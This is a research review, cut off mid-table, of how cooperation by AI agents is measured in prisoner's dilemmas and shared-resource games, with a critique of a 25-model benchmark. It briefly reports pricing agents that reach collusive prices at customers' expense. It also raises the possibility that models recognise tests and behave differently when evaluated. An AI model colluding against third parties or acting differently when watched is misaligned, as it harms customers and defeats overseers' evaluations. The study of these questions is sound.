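# Measuring cooperativeness and stable behavioural types of AI agents in multi-agent games

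## Games, learned agents and three questions about cooperation

Researchers test whether AI systems cooperate by having them play simple games and counting their choices. The games are social dilemmas, in which each player does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates. These counts might reveal a behavioural type, meaning a strategy or tendency that distinguishes one agent from another and persists over time or across situations. They might also reflect only a reaction to one prompt, partner or table of payoffs. Much of the difficulty in this field is telling the two apart.

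The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 language models a ten-round version. In each round, two players choose between two options, which the prompt labels with arbitrary letters such as J and F. The table gives the points for each combination, with the row player's first.

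| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player whose partner cooperates earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

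Game theorists write the four payoffs as $T$ (temptation, 5), $R$ (reward, 3), $P$ (punishment, 1) and $S$ (sucker's payoff, 0). Any numbers with $T > R > P > S$ make a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play, they usually also require $R \ge (T+S)/2$, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs here meet this condition because 3 exceeds 2.5.

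A player may defect in this game for two reasons, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call greed ($T > R$) and fear ($P > S$). In the stag hunt, fear is the only motive, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect. In Chicken, greed is the only motive. Both are present in the prisoner's dilemma, so a count of defections cannot distinguish them.

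### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, players see the earlier rounds, and a strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on this history. Four strategies are very common, and researchers often use them as fixed opponents, which are scripted partners that make tests of different agents comparable. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects in every later round.

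With Affonso's payoffs, ten rounds give the strategy in each row these totals:

| | vs always cooperate | vs always defect | vs tit-for-tat | vs grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Defection scores higher in a single round, but cooperation can score higher over repeated rounds if the partner reciprocates. Over ten rounds, constant defection earns 50 points against a partner who always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat it earns only 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while constant cooperation earns 30.

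The table also shows why it is hard to identify a strategy from play. The last two rows are identical, and a player who always cooperates would look the same against any partner who never defects. To separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger, a tester needs a partner who defects and then returns to cooperation. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, included a partner that defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. Tit-for-tat would have defected once in response, but GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, never cooperated with that partner again, as grim trigger would.

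Tit-for-tat became famous through Robert Axelrod, who invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran them against one another. It won that tournament and a second one with 63 entrants. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) combined the tournament results with a biological model to argue that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world and resist invasion once established. But in a tournament in the 2000s that closely replicated Axelrod's, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that success depends on which other strategies are present, so a high score partly reflects the opponents.

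When the players know which round is last, they again have a reason to defect. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 points instead of 30, because the partner has no later round in which to respond. If both players see this, both will defect in round ten. But then nothing done in round nine can affect round ten, so round nine is effectively a last round too, and the same argument applies to round eight and every round before it. This argument, called backward induction, proves that constant defection is the only strategy for both players that remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach.

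People mostly do not play this way. They treat long games of fixed length much like games of unknown length until the last few rounds, when cooperation falls (the endgame effect). According to Affonso, human cooperation in the final round of such games is typically 10 to 20 per cent. The proof assumes that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. It also assumes that a player who has seen nine rounds of mutual cooperation still expects defection in the next. Even slight doubt about the partner can make it rational to cooperate for many rounds.

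Cooperation in round three is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond self-interest, since it may benefit the agent itself. Cooperation in round ten is more informative, although Affonso concedes that a model that still cooperates then may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction.

When nobody knows which round is the last, the induction has no starting point. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability $p$. Against grim trigger, permanent cooperation has an expected total payoff of $3/(1-p)$, and permanent defection has $5 + p/(1-p)$. Cooperation does at least as well once $p$ reaches one half. Theory still does not predict cooperation, because the "folk theorem" of repeated games implies that there are equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How language model agents reshape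 price competition* that the theory describes which outcomes can last, but not which one a particular learning process will reach. To find that out, researchers have to run the agents.

### Dilemmas for groups

Two games extend the problem beyond pairs. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The version in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* has four players with 20 money units each. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the players, so a contributor gets back 0.4 of each unit paid in. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* explains that in such games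 the group does best when all members contribute the maximum, but each member has a selfish reason not to.

In a common-pool game, players cooperate by limiting what they take from a shared resource, rather than by contributing to it. The resource has a finite yield, and keeping people away from it is difficult or expensive. Suppose four boats fish a lake that holds at most 120 fish, and after each season the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. If each boat takes 15, 60 fish remain and the stock recovers to 120, so the boats can continue indefinitely. If each takes 30, the lake is empty after one season. Even a single lapse can eventually empty the lake. If one boat takes 30 in the first season while the others take 15, and every boat takes 15 from then on, the stock recovers to only 90 after the first season and 60 after the second, and the third season's catch removes all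 the remaining fish.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, list fisheries, pastures, fresh water and irrigation among real examples of common-pool resources. Simple theory predicts ruin for self-interested users, the "tragedy of the commons". But *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) points out that people have repeatedly organised themselves and avoided it, sometimes without any outside incentive.

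### Two kinds of learned agent

The scripted strategies above are fixed rules that a person wrote, whereas the agents whose cooperativeness is in doubt learned their behaviour through training. These trained agents come in two kinds.

Some are policies that come out of reinforcement learning inside the game itself. A policy maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its possible actions. At the start it acts more or less at random, and the training procedure then adjusts it according to the rewards that follow. In the method that Leibo and colleagues used, a neural network holds an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from action $a$ in situation $s$, and each experience shifts that estimate:

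$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The formula does not include the partner's reward, and each learner treats the other as part of its environment.

Leibo and colleagues applied this to Gathering, a small video game in which two players collect apples for one point each. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to leave more apples for the shooter. No single key press is "defection", so the researchers treated cooperativeness as a property of whole policies and used the rate of beam use to measure aggression. After 40 million training steps, policies from worlds with scarce apples or long removals were highly aggressive,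 while those from worlds with more apples or shorter removals were less so. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) overstates this result in saying that independent learners converge to defection, because the same algorithm produced more or less aggression depending on the environment. Later researchers tried to shift the outcome by changing the reward, for example by penalising inequality.

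Language models, by contrast, finish their training, mostly on text, before the first round, and the experimenter explains the rules in a prompt. Akata and colleagues described the payoff table in sentences, appended the history of play, and asked the model for a choice. They then added both players' answers and scores to the history and repeated the procedure for ten rounds. The model's weights don't change during the game, so whatever it "learns" about its partner is in the text of the prompt, and it starts a new game with an empty history and none of that information.

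"Learning" therefore means a lasting change in the network in research on reinforcement learning, and a response to a growing record of the game in research on language models. A policy trained in Gathering has habits stored in its weights, all learned from one game and one set of partners. A language model's tendencies come from training on many other things, and the next prompt may bring out different ones.

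### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent may have a low cooperation rate (the share of its choices that are cooperative) because it cannot work out that cooperation would benefit it, or because it can but defects anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do).

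GPT-4's refusal to resume cooperation is a useful test of the distinction between capability and propensity. Akata and colleagues asked whether the model had failed to notice that its partner wanted to cooperate again. When they told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which maximised its own points. When they told it instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. GPT-4 was therefore capable of resuming cooperation, and a sentence of context changed its propensity to do so. This is evidence against treating unforgivingness as a fixed trait of the model.

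A high cooperation rate is not always good either. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 against a partner that always defects, while the partner earns 50. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call distinguishes cooperativeness from such exploitable altruism. Its companion call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, adds that many cooperation-relevant capabilities are dual-use.

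It also matters whether a measurement describes a model or an agent. A model is the trained network, and an agent is one running copy of it, with its own role, prompt and memory. Bichler and colleagues had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market where the cheapest seller takes all the demand. Agents that saw the raw history of their rival's prices and named one price every period could keep prices well above the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically issued a probability distribution over prices, drifted towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several respects, so the comparison does not isolate one cause, but it does show that the base model alone does not determine how an agent will behave.

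### Cooperation at someone else's expense

In those markets, "cooperation" between sellers means that neither undercuts the other, so customers pay higher prices. The payoff table does not include this loss because customers are not players.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, instructed two pricing agents to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not suggest collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level. The agents' behaviour was consistent with a softened tit-for-tat. When a rival cut its price, an agent responded with low prices for several periods, though the response weakened over time. The result held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in an August 2026 update.

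Reinforcement learners can do this as well, at least in some markets. Earlier work found it with Q-learning, the method behind the formula above, when the algorithms had long enough to learn. But in the winner-takes-all markets that Bichler and colleagues studied, most of the standard learning algorithms ended near the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Fish and colleagues use it for any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without humans designing them to do so. Whichever term is used, agents that reach such outcomes would score well on a test of cooperation between the players.

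### The three questions

How should researchers measure cooperation? A single cooperation rate can hide the difference between tit-for-tat and unconditional generosity, or between an inability and an unwillingness to cooperate, so the choice of measure determines what the experiments can show.

Another question is whether an agent's tendency persists when the partner, wording or game changes. It must survive some such change to count as a behavioural type, and GPT-4's reaction to one added sentence gives reason to doubt that it does. If types do exist, it would be useful to know whether we can identify them from the first few rounds, since nobody can watch an agent for months before deploying it.

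The remaining question is whether evaluation itself changes behaviour. A prompt with ten rounds, two lettered options and a list of points looks like a textbook exercise. A model may well recognise it as one, and might then play differently than it would with real money and a real counterpart.

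## How cooperation is turned into numbers

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, which can describe a single round or a whole game. In a public goods game, the equivalent is the share of their money that players contribute. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three language models play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and repeated each game 100 times. They calculated the share of games in which the model cooperated in each round, then averaged these shares over all rounds.

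Even this count depends on choices the researchers make. Language models answer in text, and sometimes an answer names neither option. When this happened, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, asked again up to twice, then recorded a defection if the model still named neither. This rule could only lower the cooperation rate, and only slightly, because they allowed it for at most 2 per cent of decisions. They also calculated margins of error from whole games instead of single decisions. Choices within a game depend on one another, so a thousand decisions from 100 games are weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones.

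An average cooperation rate discards the order of the moves and everything the partner did. Two conditional rates restore part of this information: $p$ is the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and $q$ is the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. An agent cooperates conditionally if $p$ is higher than $q$.

Suppose a scripted partner plays the same ten moves against three agents, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

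| | Rounds 1 to 10 | Cooperation rate | $p$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted partner** | C D D C D D C C D D | | | |
| **Alternator** | C D C D C D C D C D | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Cooperates five times, then defects** | C C C C C D D D D D | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C C D D C D D C C D | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All three agents cooperate in half the rounds, but only tit-for-tat responds to its partner. The conditional rates distinguish tit-for-tat from the other two agents, but they do not separate the alternator from the agent that stops cooperating after round five. Counting changes of action, which is the basis of the switching rate, does separate them, because the alternator changes nine times and the other agent once. The conditional rates are also estimated from very little data. The partner cooperated in only four of the first nine rounds, so one different response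 would have changed $p$ by 0.25.

### Predicting a game from two rates

If an agent's choice depends only on its partner's previous move, $p$ and $q$ are enough to predict how two identical agents will play, once we know how often they cooperate in round one. Let $c(t)$ be the probability that each of them cooperates in round $t$. In the next round, an agent cooperates with probability $p$ if its partner has just cooperated, and with probability $q$ if it has not. Therefore

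$$c(t+1) = p\,c(t) + q\,\big(1-c(t)\big) = q + (p-q)\,c(t).$$

Affonso's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, are $p = 0.928$ and $q = 0.045$. Suppose two agents with these rates both cooperate in round one. The expected cooperation rate is then 0.928 in round two, 0.864 in round three and about 0.585 in round ten, with an average of about 0.76 over the ten rounds. (This is a calculation and not an observation, since Affonso tested that model only against scripted opponents.)

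Both agents in this example follow the same rule throughout, without learning or planning for the last round. Cooperation falls because an occasional unprovoked defection sets off a run of retaliation. So a falling curve alone is not evidence of an endgame effect, which would show up as an extra drop near the known last round.

If the game goes on long enough, cooperation settles at the level where $c(t+1) = c(t)$:

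$$c^{*} = \frac{q}{q + (1-p)}.$$

The long-run level of cooperation for these two agents is about 0.385. This level depends on how often an agent forgives ($q$) relative to how often it defects without provocation ($1-p$). If $q$ rose from 0.045 to 0.2 with $p$ unchanged, the level would almost double, to 0.74. If $q$ were zero, even very rare lapses would eventually end all cooperation. Average cooperation also depends on the length of the game, and the same pair would average 76 per cent over ten rounds and about 39 per cent over a thousand.

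### The same agent with different partners

In a ten-round game, an agent with these values of $p$ and $q$ would cooperate in about 94 per cent of rounds with a partner that always cooperates and 14 per cent with one that always defects. Most of the 14 per cent comes from its opening move, and the rate would approach 4.5 per cent in longer games. In a tournament with equal numbers of the two partners, the agent's overall cooperation rate would be 54 per cent. If nine partners in ten always defected, the rate would be 22 per cent, even though the agent would respond to each type of partner in the same way.

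The effect is just as large in measured data. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), language models generated strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and these strategies then played one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies scored 1.00 against each other and 0.03 against aggressive ones. Its aggressive strategies also scored 0.03 against cooperative ones, so a researcher who saw only that score could not tell whether the agent was aggressive or cooperative.

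Cooperation rates also depend on whether the partner stays the same. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners were shuffled. Phi, one of the models, moved in the opposite direction, from 28 per cent with a fixed partner to 50 per cent with shuffled ones. Phi therefore looks much less cooperative than people when partners are fixed and much more cooperative when they are shuffled.

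The opening move is the only choice in a game that the current partner cannot have influenced, so some researchers report it separately. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, did this in tournaments where agents met several opponents in turn, and they hid the opponent's identity in the first round of each match. They call the result one-shot cooperation. The name is slightly inaccurate because the match could continue for more rounds, so an agent might cooperate at the start to gain later. Earlier opponents could also influence the opening move, because the agents carried a written plan from match to match, based on their full history.

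Researchers have tried to account for the partner's behaviour by comparing the two players. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses a "good-partner rating", the share of a player's games in which it defected no more often than its partner. The rating doesn't penalise an agent for retaliating against a constant defector. But two agents that always defect against each other would both get a perfect rating, because neither defects more often than the other.

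### What $p$ and $q$ leave out

The recursion assumes that an agent ignores its own past moves. Han and colleagues tested this with five commercial models. They estimated four probabilities of cooperation instead of two, one for each combination of the agent's own last move and its partner's. If $p_{CD}$ is the probability of cooperating after the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and the other three follow the same pattern, the two main effects are

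$$\text{reciprocity} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{CC}+p_{DC})-(p_{CD}+p_{DD})\big],$$

$$\text{persistence} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{CC}+p_{CD})-(p_{DC}+p_{DD})\big].$$

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move on the agent's next move, and persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move. Han and colleagues found more persistence than reciprocity in all five models, though the margin was modest for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciprocity was negative in Qwen.

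Some of this persistence may reflect differences between agents. Half of the agents were told "You are cooperative" and half "You are selfish". If one half mostly cooperated and the other half mostly defected, pooling their rounds would make past and present moves look strongly related, even if no agent's move depended on its own last move. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat $p$ and $q$ as a complete description of an agent.

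The two-number description can fail to distinguish the well-known strategy win-stay, lose-shift from random play. This strategy repeats its last action if that action earned one of the two higher payoffs and changes it otherwise, so it cooperates after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. Against a partner that chooses at random, it has $p = q = 0.5$, the same as an agent that tosses a coin.

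Grim trigger causes a different problem, because it reacts to defections from many rounds ago. Both grim trigger and tit-for-tat have $q = 0$. Affonso describes several Google models with $q$ below 3 per cent as "grudge-holders" and calls the pattern consistent with grim trigger, but a low $q$ is just as consistent with tit-for-tat. The two strategies differ in $p$, but only against some partners. Against one that defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine, tit-for-tat has $p = 1$ and grim trigger has $p = 0$. Against one that always cooperates, both have $p = 1$. If a researcher pools grim trigger's games against these two partners, its $p$ is 0.53. So conditional rates also depend on the mix of opponents, unless the agent reacts only to the previous round.

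The names of these rates can also mislead. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* defines forgivingness as the fraction of a partner's defections after which the player cooperates in the next round, which is $q$. Tit-for-tat has no forgiveness under this definition. Yet Fontana and colleagues list it among the forgiving strategies, and their measure takes into account whether a player keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperation. The same moves can therefore count as forgiving in one paper and unforgiving in another.

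Looking further back would solve some of these problems, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) points out that two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma have 16 possible outcomes, so a strategy that remembers two rounds needs 16 conditional probabilities. One that remembers three needs 64. A ten-round game provides at most eight choices for estimating the 16 probabilities, and many of the possible histories will never occur.

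### Inferring a strategy from play

Another method is to compare an agent's moves with a list of known strategies and pick the best match. Two strategies can't be told apart if they prescribe the same action after every history that occurred. More rounds don't help if they keep producing the same history, as they do when neither player ever defects.

A scripted partner can produce the histories that matter. If it cooperates, defects twice and then cooperates again, its first four moves are enough to separate five standard strategies by round five:

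| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner** | C | D | D | C | either |
| **Always cooperate** | C | C | C | C | C |
| **Always defect** | D | D | D | D | D |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | C | D | D | C |
| **Grim trigger** | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | C | C | D | C | C |

This works only if the agent makes no mistakes. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only in the fifth round, so one mistake there would make either strategy look like the other. The partner that Akata and colleagues used against GPT-4 gives several chances to see this difference, but it defects only once.

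The *strategy method* asks people how they would act in each possible situation, so researchers don't have to wait for the informative situations to arise in play. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a variant of it in a one-shot public goods game. They asked participants how much they would contribute for each level of contribution by the others. They classed people who would always contribute nothing as free riders, and people whose contributions rose with the others' as conditional cooperators. About a third of the participants were free riders and half were conditional cooperators.

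In *Conditional Cooperation* (2007), Gächter concluded from this and similar evidence that "there are types of players". Fischbacher and colleagues also thought the mixture of types could explain why contributions start high and then decline in most repeated public goods experiments. Conditional cooperators contribute less as they see others contribute less, much as in the recursion above.

The strategy method assumes that people would act on their schedule if the situation arose. It also shows only that people differ in one game at one time, not that each person's type lasts. With a language model, a researcher could record real choices instead of stated intentions by presenting each possible history in a new conversation and recording the next move. The model would carry no memory between conversations. But some histories would contain moves that the model would never have made, and it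 might respond unusually to them.

**Estimating the shares of several strategies.** Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) developed *strategy frequency estimation* for people who had played repeated games in a laboratory. The researcher chooses a list of strategies and looks for the mixture that makes the observed choices most likely. If player $i$ made $n_i$ choices, of which $m_{ik}$ are the ones strategy $k$ would have made, a basic version maximises

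$$\ln L = \sum_i \ln \sum_k \phi_k\,\beta^{\,m_{ik}}(1-\beta)^{\,n_i-m_{ik}}.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the share of players who use strategy $k$, and $\beta$ is the probability that a player carries out the chosen strategy correctly in a given round. The method allows for mistakes, but it assumes that each player keeps to one strategy, that mistakes are equally likely in every round, and that the list includes the strategies players actually use.

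The last assumption can fail badly. For example, the alternator from the first table is not on a list of always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Tit-for-tat would have made six of the alternator's ten moves, and each of the other strategies five. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.9, tit-for-tat is nine times as likely as any of the others, although the alternator ignores its partner. If the method also estimates $\beta$ from this history, the estimate is only 0.6, barely better than chance. A report that gives strategy shares without $\beta$ omits the main warning that none of the strategies fits.

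Fontana and colleagues applied a version of the method to language models. Their list of strategies came from studies of people, where it covered more than 75 per cent of the samples, but it may not cover models as well. They scored each game separately against every strategy. The scores need not add up to one, so they measure how closely play resembles each strategy, not what share of a population uses it. The models played against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Such partners produce varied histories, but cooperating with them never makes them more likely to cooperate, so always defecting earns the most.

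According to Fontana and colleagues, the human results depend on the game. When repeated games were likely to end soon and the temptation to defect was large, 70 to 90 per cent of people's strategies most resembled always defect. When the game was likely to continue and temptation was smaller, tit-for-tat accounted for more of the strategies. A strategy inferred from one payoff table may therefore be a response to that table.

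**Training a classifier.** Researchers write programs that play known strategies, add random mistakes, and train a classifier to recognise which program produced each game. They then use it to classify games played by language models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift), with either no mistakes or mistakes in 5 per cent of moves. The best classifier, a neural network that reads a game round by round, was about 94 per cent accurate on the games with mistakes.

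That figure is the accuracy on games that one of the four strategies produced. Nobody knows a language model's true strategy, so the classifier's accuracy on the model's games can't be measured. Huynh and colleagues kept only games in which the classifier assigned more than 90 per cent probability to one strategy, to remove ambiguous cases. But the classifier has to divide its probability among the four options, and it can be confident even when none of them produced the game. Discarding the uncertain games also makes the model's play look closer to textbook strategies than it is as a whole. Huynh and colleagues also noticed that a single label hides cases where several strategies fit equally well, and added rules that list all of those strategies.

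Han and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, handled this more carefully. They first checked whether one, several or none of the four strategies matched all ten moves, and reported these cases separately. When several matched, the classifier could choose only among those, and it determined the label alone only when none matched. Most games matched no strategy exactly, including 94.6 per cent of those labelled tit-for-tat and 97.1 per cent of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. They therefore say that the labels show resemblance to a strategy and do not identify the rule a model is following. This seems right, and it means that ten rounds are usually too few to support a statement such as "this model plays tit-for-tat".

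### Measuring the whole group

The measures so far describe individual agents. For groups that share a resource, Perolat and colleagues proposed measures of the outcome instead, because no single number captured how such a group was doing. If agent $i$ collects a total reward $R^i$ in a game of $T$ steps with $N$ agents, efficiency is the group's total reward per step, and equality is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i},$$

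which equals 1 when everyone receives the same amount. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so it is low when the group uses up a resource early.

The four boats and the lake of 120 fish from the previous section show how these measures can disagree. Over ten seasons, four patterns of fishing give these results:

| | Fish caught per season | Equality | Sustainability |
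|---|---|---|---|
| **Every boat takes 15 each season** | 60 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| **One boat takes 45 and the others 5 each season** | 60 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| **One boat takes 30 in season one, then all take 15** | 19.5 | 0.94 | 2.0 |
| **Every boat takes 30 in season one** | 12 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Equality is informative only alongside efficiency, because emptying the lake at once gives perfect equality by leaving all the boats equally badly off. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reports that inequality was lowest after a collapse, because nobody received anything. If nobody ever collects any reward, the formula divides by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent this, so a completely ruined group counts as perfectly equal.

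High efficiency does not prove that agents are cooperative either. Perolat and colleagues trained agents to collect apples, which grew back faster where more apples remained nearby. At the start the agents moved at random, and efficiency was close to its peak because they harvested too poorly to deplete the apples. As they improved, they stripped the area bare, until they were collecting less than half as many apples as at the start. Efficiency later recovered because the agents learned to hit one another with a beam, rather than to harvest with restraint. The beam removed its victim from the game for 25 steps, which left fewer agents harvesting at any time. Peace, a fourth measure, counts the agents not in such a time-out, and it fell while efficiency and sustainability rose.

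Researchers can count contributions directly in some games. For example, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) measured how many cells of waste agents cleaned in the game Cleanup. This measures cooperative effort separately from its result, but it works only in games with a recognisable cooperative act.

For comparisons between games with different payoffs, a group's total payoff $W$ can be placed on a scale between two reference points:

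$$e = \frac{W - W_{\text{Nash}}}{W_{\text{Pareto}} - W_{\text{Nash}}}.$$

$W_{\text{Nash}}$ is the total at the Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. $W_{\text{Pareto}}$ is the total at a Pareto-efficient outcome, one where no player could gain without another losing. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives a total of 2 points per round and mutual cooperation gives 6, so a total of 2 scores 0 on the scale and a total of 6 scores 1.

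Researchers need to choose the reference points carefully. Exploitation is also Pareto-efficient in this game, because the player who gets 0 can gain only if the player who gets 5 loses, so researchers normally have to specify the efficient outcome with the highest total payoff. In a repeated game of unknown length, mutual cooperation can itself be an equilibrium. The upper and lower points would then be the same, leaving no distance to measure, unless the lower point comes from the single-round game.

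Even with both points fixed, the scale and the cooperation rate can diverge. Suppose two players together cooperate in half of their choices. If they cooperate in the same rounds and defect in the same rounds, they together average 4 points a round and $e$ is 0.5. If each chooses at random, $e$ is 0.625. If one always cooperates and the other always defects, they total 5 points a round and $e$ is 0.75, the highest of the three, although one player exploits the other in every round.

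An agent's own score is an even worse measure of how cooperative it is. In the games that Han and colleagues ran, an agent's score had almost no correlation with how often it cooperated ($-0.015$) but correlated very strongly with how often its partner cooperated ($0.916$).

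## Experiments that compare models in standard games

Affonso compared 25 language models from seven developers in 38 games, including the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The models made 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials, each a complete game that usually lasted ten rounds. Ten of the games count towards a model's cooperation rate: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games, and one game each about a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally among the diners, and a bar worth visiting only when it is not crowded.

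Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' scores were much closer in coordination and competition games. Affonso concludes that the models share strategic competence but have different "strategic personalities", and that a model's developer is the best predictor of how cooperative it is.

A single cooperation rate pooled across the ten games is somewhat hard to interpret, because cooperation does not mean the same thing in all of them. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points, while the other payoffs stay at 3, 1 and 0. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. The bar game has no obviously cooperative choice. Affonso also describes the range of rates as "48-fold",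 but the gap of 70 percentage points is a better description, because the ratio is very sensitive to the lowest rate, GPT-5 Nano's 1.5 per cent. If that model had cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds, the difference would be 24-fold.

### Some models met more cooperative partners

Sixteen mostly smaller models played against one another, against copies of themselves and against scripted strategies, with five trials for each combination. The nine larger models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only against scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination. They therefore have 56 to 90 cooperation trials each, while the other sixteen have 262 to 616.

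Fewer trials mean wider margins of error (64 to 79 per cent for Opus 4.6), but the difference in partners matters more. These three models show how much it varied:

| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Partner had just cooperated | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% | 71.5% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% | 39.8% |
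| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% | 1.5% |

The published gap in cooperation rates between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, is 32 points, but it would shrink to between 14 and 19 points if both models had the same partners. If Haiku 4.5 kept its own conditional rates but had Opus 4.6's partners, its overall rate would rise to about 52.5 per cent. If Opus 4.6 had Haiku 4.5's partners instead, its rate would fall to about 54 per cent. Affonso takes the uncorrected gap of about 30 points between Anthropic's small and large models as a sign that the company's training makes more capable models more cooperative.

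The correction is rough because partners such as tit-for-tat respond to the model's moves, so Opus 4.6's own cooperation led to some of its partners' cooperation. A large part of the published gap could still come from the experiment's design. The design could not explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since that model would cooperate in only about 2 per cent of rounds even with a partner that always cooperated.

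The claim about developers is weaker. Affonso states that the developer explains more of the variance in cooperation than model size, reasoning or generation does, but the table cited for this lists only each developer's averages and ranges. When calculated from the 25 published rates, the share of variance explained by developer is about 40 per cent, but random groups of the same sizes would explain 25 per cent on average. Three of the seven developers have only one model in the sample, and the four most cooperative models, all from Anthropic, played only with scripted partners.

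### Changes between versions

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's. The picture is clearer with the models sorted by product line:

| | Partners | Cooperation rate in successive versions |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Mini** | Models and scripts | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
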